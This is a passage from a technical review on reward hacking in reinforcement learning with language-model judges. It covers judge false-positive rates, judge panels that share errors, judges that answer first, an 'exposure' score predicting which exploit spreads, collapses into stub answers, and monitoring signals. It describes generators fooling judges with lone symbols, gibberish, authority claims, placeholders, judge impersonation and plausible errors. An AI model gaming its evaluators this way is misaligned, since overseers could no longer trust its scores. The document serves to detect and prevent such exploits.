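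Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, weighted by importance, all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Using larger generators, up to 32 billion parameters, didn't change the pattern for the weak judge on medical questions.

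The difference held on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The generator trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The strong judge gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits, but they were of much the same kinds. Both judges credited a compound criterion when the response met only part of it, inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Even a better judge probably wouldn't remove such errors completely. The strong judge's record was stable, but in experiments by Liu and colleagues, exploitation of the same model rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Step counts aren't exactly comparable across set-ups, but a judge that holds up for a few hundred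 steps may still fail later.

A judge can apply its rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three reference models chose the trained generator's answer over the untrained one's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained generator's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

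The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues ran one seed per setting, and their reference models could share faults with the training judges. In their checks, though, the reference models agreed with human graders about as well as human experts agree with one another.

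### How far approval can drift from accuracy

Where answers have a known solution, simple arithmetic limits how much a judge can overstate accuracy. Let a be the share of the generator's answers that are right. The judge accepts right answers at a rate of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and wrong ones at the false-positive rate, FPR. Its pass rate is therefore

pass rate = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR.

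Subtracting the accuracy a gives the judge-truth gap:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR.

FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A generator that is right 95% of the time can inflate its pass rate by at most five percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can inflate it by up to 80. The judge can be unsound even when the gap is zero. If half the answers are right and both error rates are 0.3, the two kinds of error cancel and the pass rate equals the accuracy.

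The self-play experiments that included the Gemma-3-12B runs described earlier show how large the gap can become. Their main runs used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The generator wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and a self-judge, also Qwen3-4B, scored them without a reference solution. The experimenters then trained the generator on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. After two iterations, they compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers to 1,319 test questions.

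The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three seeds, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The gap between them therefore grew from 0.52 to 0.74, out of a possible 0.80. Dividing each gap by the share of wrong answers, 0.80, gives a minimum false-positive rate of 0.65 before training and 0.925 afterwards. The actual rate would be higher if the judge also rejected some right answers.

The generator solved only 20% of the problems when the experimenters switched off its reasoning and asked for a short structured answer. With reasoning on, it solves 93% of them. The gap is also far smaller with reasoning on, because the formula limits it to at most seven points at 93% accuracy. The headline figures therefore describe a generator that is usually wrong, which is unusual on school maths but common on hard tasks.

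A programming test made the task hard without suppressing reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and the judge picked the ones it rated highest. As the number of candidates grew from one to 16, the gap between the judge's approval and the unit-test pass rate rose from 0.20 to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The test used best-of-n sampling, so it supports the claim about selection pressure but not about training.

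Larger models didn't close the gap on GSM8K either. For Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the gap after training ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 on a 128-question subset. These runs changed the generator and the judge together, so they don't isolate the effect of a larger judge. Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison.

### Why a panel shares a blind spot

Several judges should be harder to fool at once than one if they have different weaknesses. On GSM8K, however, the wrong answers that training against the Qwen3-4B self-judge had encouraged also fooled models from other families. Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 and Gemma-3-12B's from 0.76 to 0.92, although neither was used in training. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the new wrong answers.

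A strict panel of three judges, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, accepts an answer only if all three do. After training, it still accepted a mean of 65% of the wrong answers across three seeds, and 55% in the most favourable seed. In that seed, the most sceptical judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. If the three judges had made their errors independently, the panel would have accepted 47%.

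These were tests of finished generators. *Checking the Checkers* lists judge aggregation as a remedy that nobody had tested in reinforcement learning, but the self-play experiments did use DPO to train a generator against the strict panel. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73% over three seeds, with accuracy unchanged. The rate for a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Training against three judges at once seems to have pushed the generator towards errors that language models in general fail to catch.

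The experimenters also offer a proof that a panel cannot escape this. Suppose every answer has a plausibility s, and the probability qᵢ(s) that judge i accepts it never falls as s rises. Suppose also that, once s is given, the judges' verdicts are independent. Now take any voting rule under which an extra vote in favour never turns acceptance into rejection. Unanimity, a majority and a weighted vote all qualify. Such a rule accepts whenever all the judges do, so its acceptance probability is at least

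q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × q_N(s).

If the generator can make wrong answers plausible enough that each judge almost always accepts them, then all the judges will almost always accept them together. Three judges that each independently accept a wrong answer half the time will all accept it 12.5% of the time. If the generator raises each judge's acceptance rate to 95%, all three will accept a wrong answer 86% of the time.

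The proof is valid, but its assumptions may not hold. It assumes that plausibility is a single quantity to which all the judges respond in the same direction, and that no judge keeps rejecting some wrong answers however plausible they look. A judge that runs the code or looks up a source could violate both assumptions. The generator must also be able to make wrong answers that plausible, which no theorem guarantees. In the experiments, training against a Llama judge alone left a gap of 0.40, a substantial failure but well short of the theoretical limit.

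Static studies of judge panels support the idea of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the answer. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

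Nine judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

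The human annotators disagreed on many of these items, so a model's "error" could sometimes be a defensible reading. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by the level of human disagreement, but that disagreement explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

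A panel can still outperform a typical single judge, and it removes quirks that belong to one model. But its unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be, especially after a generator has trained against one of the panel's members or a similar model. A later section covers the related method of averaging several reward models to restrain the generator, and the separate evidence on it.

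### A judge that answers first

The GSM8K judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted most wrong answers, although it solves 93% of these problems on its own and so could have caught most of the errors. The experimenters first instructed it to solve each problem independently and to reject if uncertain, but its false-positive rate on a sample of 128 answers was still 0.719.

They then required the judge, which still saw the generator's answer, to write down its own answer before comparing the two. The system accepted the generator's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, or about one accepted error in this small sample. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. For a Llama-3.1-8B judge, the same change raised discrimination (J) from 0.08 to 0.91 over three seeds.

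In a stricter version, the judge must give its own final answer before it sees the generator's. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after the generator's training.

Matching works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If the judge can't see the candidate, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on the questions the generator got wrong. For the GSM8K judge, that limit is about 0.07. The rate under the earlier instruction was 0.719, about ten times as high, which shows that the candidate was still influencing the verdict even though the judge was told to work independently.

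The experimenters also used the blind version as the training reward. Over three seeds and both iterations, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on the same questions. The generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat under either reward. Even a reward based on the known answers raised it by only 0.03, so these short runs could show that the blind judge keeps rejecting wrong answers, but not how much a generator can learn from it. The experimenters did not train against a judge that answers first with the candidate in view, so it is unknown whether that judge would stay reliable as a reward.

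The main limit is the judge's own ability. On the programming problems, where the experimenters selected among 16 candidates, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8B judge. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637. Increasing the judge's size from 8B to 14B brought almost no further improvement.

A weak judge will also reject correct work. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often write their own reference solution without being asked, and that these references are more often wrong on harder problems. In 39% of the cases where judges rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, the judge had written a wrong reference. The DeepMind judge described earlier could solve about 66% of its problems. If it accepted only answers that matched its own, the generator would get little reward for solving the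 remaining third, where it has the most to learn. A judge strong enough to avoid this is close to an answer key, and the generator's written argument no longer affects the verdict.

Matching also requires an answer that a program can compare. For an essay or a piece of advice, the judge can write its own version first, but it still has to decide which is better. On the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 had instructions to write its own answer first, and the exploit found by Liu and colleagues still succeeded. In the example they print, the generator had rewritten the request to include invented requirements. GPT-4.1 answered the rewritten request and then judged that the generator's response matched its own answer perfectly.

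## Predicting which flaw will be exploited first

A generator may leave many of a judge's flaws unexploited. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* with two judges for maths problems with known answers. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and the other was a copy they had fine-tuned to compare answers with a reference. Each judge graded only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They trained the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with 1,024 prompts per step, eight outputs per prompt and no KL penalty.

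The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on a static test, but after about 450 steps the generator trained against it had learned to satisfy it with a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of gibberish. The generator trained with the original judge found no exploit.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of fake answer on both judges, using 471 problems. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

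| Fake answer | Original judge (not exploited) | Fine-tuned judge (exploited) |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Claims of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 12.3% | 18.8% |

The fine-tuned judge did worse on average, but the original judge also failed often and accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge. The figure for empty symbols is an average over several symbols. When Lyu and colleagues tested "{" alone, the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%. A single string's false-positive rate could differ from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points.

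### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the generator writes it and the judge accepts it. How often the generator writes a given kind of output before training is its propensity. Exposure is the propensity multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that output. Lyu and colleagues state it per training step:

rewarded exploits per step = outputs per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

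They predicted that the generator would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. To test this, they used the 13 kinds of fake answer from Huang and colleagues and added a 14th, reasoning openers such as "Thought process:". Their 1.5-billion-parameter generator produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step.

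Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They rotated the doses across three starting generators, so each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This changed the generator's propensity to produce a pattern but not a judge's false-positive rate for it, so they could separate the two factors.

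In 24 of the 36 main runs, four judges each scored the generators on hard and on easy problems. Another nine runs used three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs used a generator trained on the same examples without any patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 outputs per step. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that were wrong answers of that kind, but accepted by the judge, rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two consecutive tests. Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure score before training.

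In all 12 runs where the generator exploited a pattern, it started with the one that had the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

They then ran ten more experiments in which the rankings disagreed. Six started from generators seeded with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In one of these runs, the judge accepted 90% of bare claims that the answer could be proved, but only 61% of claims of authority. The generator wrote claims of authority more often (2.1% against 0.6%), which gave claims of authority an exposure of 3.33, compared with 1.35 for claims of proof. The generator exploited claims of authority first, at step 60.

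In the other four experiments, Lyu and colleagues repeated a main run but added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might to patch a known flaw. The table shows how often the top pattern in each ranking was exploited first.

| Ranking | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) | Patched runs (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
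| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The follow-up runs test exposure fairly but are harsh on the other rankings, because Lyu and colleagues chose cases where exposure disagreed with at least one of them. They also trained the two-pattern generators only when the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the second highest, so cases with closer exposures are largely untested. The 12 main runs aren't fully independent, because they came from three starting generators.

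The false-positive rate alone is still useful for ruling patterns out. When an exploited and an unexploited pattern are picked at random from the 24 runs with the first four judges, the exploited one has the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. Exposure helps most in choosing among patterns that the judge readily accepts.

The patched runs also show that a single patch may achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the generator exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first. It exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

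### Auditing a judge before training

The method needs a judge, a starting generator and a list of suspected exploits.

1. Collect candidate exploits. Published lists are a start, and a developer can generate more. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing, which feeds many constructed answers to a verifier and a stricter reference, then flags those that only the verifier accepts.
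2. Measure the judge's false-positive rate for each exact string, with the same prompt, settings and truncation as in training. Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems.
3. Sample the starting generator on the training problems and count each pattern. They drew 4,000 outputs, about 5% of the number in a full run.
4. Multiply the two rates by the number of outputs per step.
5. Compare the result with 1.92, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs.

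Suppose the generator writes "{" in 1.2% of its outputs and the fine-tuned judge accepts it 63% of the time. With 256 outputs per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.012 × 0.63, or about 1.9, right at the threshold. With the original judge, which accepts "{" 13% of the time, the exposure would be only 0.4.

Among the 21 seeded main runs on hard problems, the generator exploited a pattern in 12 of the 13 runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight runs with lower exposure. The exception had an exposure of 2.74. The threshold came from the runs with the first four judges, and it correctly classified eight of the nine runs with the other three judges.

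Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will start. Lyu and colleagues fitted a line to the main runs that puts the start at about step 281/x^1.03 for an exposure of x, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. An exposure of 1.9 gives about step 145, with a 90% window from about step 80 to step 270. This near-inverse relation makes sense if exploitation needs a certain number of rewarded examples. In the main runs, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation always began within the predicted window, but early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

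The threshold of 1.92 probably doesn't carry over to other batch sizes. GRPO averages its update over the batch, so two rewarded exploits among 8,192 outputs should move the generator less than two among 256. A longer run or a different learning rate could also shift the threshold. The ranking of patterns is safer to reuse than the threshold.

An audit can only rank the patterns on its list. A developer who has a hidden check can run it and the judge on the same sampled outputs to find wrong answers that the judge accepts, including kinds that nobody thought to list. A sample of 4,000 is large enough for this at the scale of these experiments, because a pattern with an exposure of 1.92 would produce about 30 accepted examples. The sample can still miss rarer patterns, since one that never appears in it could have a propensity of up to 0.075%, or an exposure of about 0.19.

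### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

The core experiments included 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems. The untrained generator had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, the generator exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 failed to spread on easy problems. The judges accepted 14.7% of the fake answers in both sets, so they weren't stricter on the easy problems.

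The difference arises because GRPO gives an accepted output a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of outputs on hard problems, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7–2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61–67%, and the advantage was only 0.7–0.8.

Rejected exploits matter too, because they push the generator away from the pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f and a share q of all outputs, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

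(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

For a pattern the judge accepts 63% of the time, this is about 1.0 when q is 0.21 and about zero when q is 0.64. On easy problems, the judge accepts the generator's ordinary answers about as often as "{", so switching to "{" gains nothing.

The same formula helps explain the one wrong prediction in the patched runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of the generator's outputs overall, so the fake message had almost no advantage and didn't spread. Lyu and colleagues tested a second score that multiplies this average advantage by the propensity. On the core runs, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, ordering 99.3% of random pairs correctly. It also picked the wrong pattern in the failed case, but it ranked the actual first exploit second,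 while exposure ranked it third.

A developer should therefore run the audit separately on the hardest training problems. A low average exposure can hide a subset where the generator rarely succeeds and an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded output. The two problem sets differed in source as well as difficulty. Lyu and colleagues found that the gap in advantages persisted within a single source, but they never trained on a single source alone.

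A generator may also be more likely to try an exploit when the task is harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with planted loopholes. Most cheated more often as the games became harder, without further training.

### When one exploit replaces another

In six of the seeded runs, a second pattern spread after the first. In one of these, the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. At the start, the generator wrote "{" about four times as often as "Thought process:", and "{" became the first exploit at step 40. "Thought process:" followed at step 50 and had replaced "{" by step 300.

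The average-advantage formula explains the switch. At first, the judge accepted about 21% of outputs, so both patterns had a clear advantage, and "{" spread first because it was more common. Once "{" filled most groups, the share of accepted outputs rose to about 69%. The average advantage of "{" was then near zero, while that of "Thought process:" was still (0.86 − 0.69)/√(0.69 × 0.31), or about 0.37. In all six runs, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

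This is hard to predict from the starting exposures. In the three two-pattern runs where it happened, the later pattern had an initial exposure of 0.89 to 1.46, below the threshold. The generator must also still be writing the later pattern after the first takeover. In another run, the judge preferred the second pattern by 90% to 61%, but the generator had stopped writing it, and the first exploit remained. A developer could sample the generator again during training to update the propensities, although Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

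### Unseeded, larger and rubric-trained generators

The evidence for exposure as a predictor comes from one small generator, trained on integer-answer maths for 300 steps without a KL penalty. In the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The two-pattern runs used far fewer planted examples, but still many more than the generator would have produced naturally. None of the three control runs led to exploitation. Another run without planted patterns, against the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues, produced only five of the fake answers in 76,800 outputs.

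Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter generator found its exploits without seeding. Its much larger batches may have helped. At the natural rate Lyu and colleagues measured in their generator, a batch of 8,192 outputs would contain about 0.9 fake answers on average, compared with 0.03 in a batch of 256. Nobody measured how often the larger generator produced "{" or gibberish before training, so we don't know whether exposure would have predicted those exploits.

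In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how soon cheating became dominant in 325 coding runs, using generators of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most of these runs, the generator could earn full reward by writing its own trivial tests. Cheating did not always become dominant sooner when it was more common at the start. It tended to do so sooner when the generator produced more outputs per prompt or trained on easy problems first. Starting with easy problems may have this effect because it groups the hard ones together later, when few correct solutions compete with cheating.

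Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct, cheating or other output on each prompt. From ten runs of the 0.6B model, it learns how rewarding one kind of output on one prompt affects the rest. It predicted when cheating would reach half of the 4B model's outputs, with an average error of 11.3% across eight training recipes. When five real runs of the same recipe served as the forecast instead, the error was 23.5%. Each environment had one planted loophole, so this method predicts when cheating will take over but not which of several exploits will come first.

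Chance also matters. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which training collapsed in only five of ten otherwise identical runs.

Exposure can also fail to predict exploits that accompany correct work. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained generators of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. They found that a rare phrase could still spread if it tended to appear in correct answers, because training reinforced the phrase along with the answers. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers faded. The patterns in the study by Lyu and colleagues contained no real work, so they couldn't spread in this way.

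The same association affects how much damage an exploit does. When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the generator mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word in front. When it rewarded "python", the generator wrote code and made up its output. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

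Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with rubric judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter generator on general instructions or medical questions and added a bonus to the rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. During the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of finding the feature in good answers by the odds of finding it in poor ones, so a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

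| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the generator exploited a feature earlier when it was more closely associated with good answers. But the feature's starting frequency may also have differed, and six runs are too few to separate the two effects. In two other settings, the generator never exploited the bonus, and Wang and colleagues suggest the rewarded feature was too rare there.

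With ordinary rubric judges, there may be no single first exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their medical and science runs. The three kinds of error described earlier (partly met criteria, inferred claims and imprecise matches) each made up 29–36% of cases, and these shares barely changed during training, even as the weak judge's errors became more frequent. When a generator exploits several weaknesses together, the total rate of wrongly credited criteria is more useful than a ranking of individual exploits.

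## Recognising a run that has gone wrong

The reward curve of a failed run often looks like that of a successful one. Reward stays low or climbs slowly at first, rises quickly once the generator finds something the judge overrates, and levels off near the maximum.

A simple model explains this shape. Suppose the generator writes an exploit with probability p, and the judge accepts only the exploit. A single weight z controls p, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In very large groups, the average GRPO update to z is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and each small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The exploit's share therefore grows at a rate proportional to

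(p(1 − p))^1.5.

If an exploit starts at 0.1% of outputs and grows to 90%, the rise to 10% takes 84% of the time and the rise from 10% to 90% takes the remaining 16%. With groups of eight, the slow phase is even longer because most groups contain no exploit and provide no training signal.

A rare but genuine skill would spread in the same way, so the reward curve can't distinguish mastery from exploitation.

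### A collapse into near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a clear example, in which the generator's answers collapsed into bare openers. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, made one pass through 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset and wrote four answers to each. The judge, about ten times as large, had a reference answer to each question and replied yes or no. The experimenters trained the generator with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

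During the failed run, the answers shrank sharply to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. A healthy run showed neither change. The KL penalty was evidently too weak to stop the collapse, but the surge in divergence was a clear warning.

The experimenters then gave the finished generator 5,000 new questions. One two-word opener made up 94.26% of its outputs, and twelve similar phrases, which introduce a solution without starting one, brought the total to 99.2%. The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs.

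Validating the judge on normal answers would not have exposed the problem. On 500 such answers, it agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88. But when the experimenters submitted ten trivial replies to questions from five benchmarks, the judge accepted 66.8% of them on average.

They suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the generator's. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. The false-positive rate for trivial replies fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of more general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving probably explains the maths errors better than the NaturalReasoning ones. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority of five verdicts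 raised the rate on GSM8K to 95.5%.

### A judge that did the generator's work

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to propose research ideas. Each prompt contained a research question drawn from a published paper. The judge received the question, the model's idea and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposed method matched the abstract and 0 otherwise. Training used Dr. GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty.

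In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The generator had stopped proposing ideas and was submitting an answer template with placeholders for the reasoning and the idea. The judge filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract and found a good match. Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1, and then modified the judge.

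This differs from exploiting a surface preference, such as a liking for long answers. A judge with that preference gives too much credit to an answer the generator did write. Here, the judge may have compared the two ideas correctly, but it had written one of them itself. Correcting a bias towards length or tone would not have helped, and a more capable judge might have filled in the missing idea even better. If *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* is right about self-solving, its judge had a related weakness.

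One way to counter this is to make the judge quote the generator's text. *OPD Before RL* (2026) did so for a different exploit, in which responses earned credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. A second grader, Qwen3-32B, regraded responses that contained such claims. It was told to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. An empty template contains nothing to quote, and a program can check that each quotation appears in the response.

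### When each patch brings a new exploit

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model judged each prediction against the real reply, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one point for including the same information.

The reward climbed to about 1.4 out of 2 for a generator that replied directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. To check the result, two annotators compared the generators' replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, while the generators trained on the judge's scores won none.

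The average log-probability that the generators assigned to real replies also fell, from −3.56 before training to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with reasoning. This measure is less direct, because it also falls when a generator settles on a narrow range of good replies, but the human comparisons rule out that explanation.

The generators had learned to raise their scores by writing very long replies, repeating recent turns word for word, reaffirming details that nobody had questioned and asking needless clarifying questions. Some replies hedged by offering several alternatives in parentheses, which gave the judge more chances to find a match.

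Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward term based on length, but other exploits then appeared. All of the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. That is encouraging, but the generators had adapted to the Qwen judge, and one trained against Opus might have found different exploits.

### Four kinds of exploit

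Exploits differ in which weakness of the judge they use, and this affects how easily a developer can spot them.

Empty or trivial outputs, such as single symbols, gibberish and opening phrases with no answer after them, score well because the judge makes errors on text unlike any real answer. They are easy to recognise on sight, but a check for short answers can miss long gibberish.

Surface preferences reward features that often accompany good work, such as length, a confident tone or the expected vocabulary. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points to medical rubrics that give credit for advice to see a doctor, which a generator can satisfy with a stock disclaimer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar case from automatic prompt optimisation, which changes no weights. An optimiser detected that a judge favoured certain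 keywords and rewrote an agent's prompt to require them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Other exploits use the judge's tendency to complete or obey text. They include placeholders, claims that a response meets the rubric, invented rules that justify a refusal, and passages that impersonate the judge. These outputs may look odd to a person, but a score or a length curve won't show why they succeeded.

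Plausible errors are wrong answers that the judge can't tell from right ones, like those that passed the self-judge on school maths. They are normal in length and varied in wording, and a reader without the relevant expertise may accept them too.

A single run can produce several kinds of exploit. In the DeepMind run without a critic, Kenton and colleagues found authoritative language, unjustified mathematical shortcuts, claims that the problem was flawed and impersonation of the judge. Filters for known exploits therefore can't replace a general check on quality.

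### What to monitor

No single signal covers all four kinds.

| Signal | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden check on a sample | Any exploit that makes answers wrong, including plausible errors | Faults outside what the check measures |
| Judge's error rates over time | Growing exploitation, even while accuracy still improves | Small changes when few outputs are wrong |
| Output length | Collapse into stubs, padding | Exploits of normal length |
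| Diversity of outputs | Convergence on a template | Varied exploits |
| Second judge | Weaknesses peculiar to the training judge | Weaknesses that both judges share |
| Reading the highest-scored outputs | New and unexpected exploits | Errors the reader can't recognise |

For the hidden check, the threshold that Lyu and colleagues used to define exploitation can also serve as an alarm. It was a rise of five percentage points in wrong but accepted outputs of one kind. Every ten training steps, their generator answered each of 100 test problems twice, so the threshold was ten more such outputs out of 200. Measuring the rise from the start of training keeps the judge's initial errors from triggering the alarm. The tests added only about 8% to the number of outputs the generator had to write.

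The metric used to check whether a run has gone wrong must stay out of the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a metric used in the loss or to decide when to stop comes under optimisation pressure itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training while reward kept rising, but giving the evaluator known answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. This is a good use of a few labels, but the developer then needs other labelled prompts to measure accuracy independently.

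Tracking the judge's errors over time can reveal a problem that accuracy alone hides, since a generator may learn real skills and exploits together. In the DeepMind run, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the generator learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. The main difficulty is sample size. If half of 200 outputs are wrong and the judge accepts 20% of those, the standard error of the false-positive rate is four percentage points. If only 20 outputs are wrong, the standard error is about nine points, and a developer would have to pool several tests to detect a moderate change.

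Comparing reward on training and validation prompts is much less useful. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two with a language-model judge than with rewards based on the known answers. An exploit that works on new problems raises both rewards, so a small gap is not evidence of real learning.

Length and diversity are easy to record, and both would have exposed the near-empty answers early. Diversity can also reveal exploits when answers are of normal length. For example, the generator in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* wrote increasingly formulaic reasoning that had little to do with the task. A change in length, diversity or KL divergence is a reason to investigate but not proof of failure, since a generator may also become briefer or more consistent as it improves.

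Another easily computed signal is the share of prompts for which every output gets full marks. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, this share had reached 41.2% by step 600. A high share is harmless if the generator has mastered the prompts, so developers can treat it only as a reason to look more closely.

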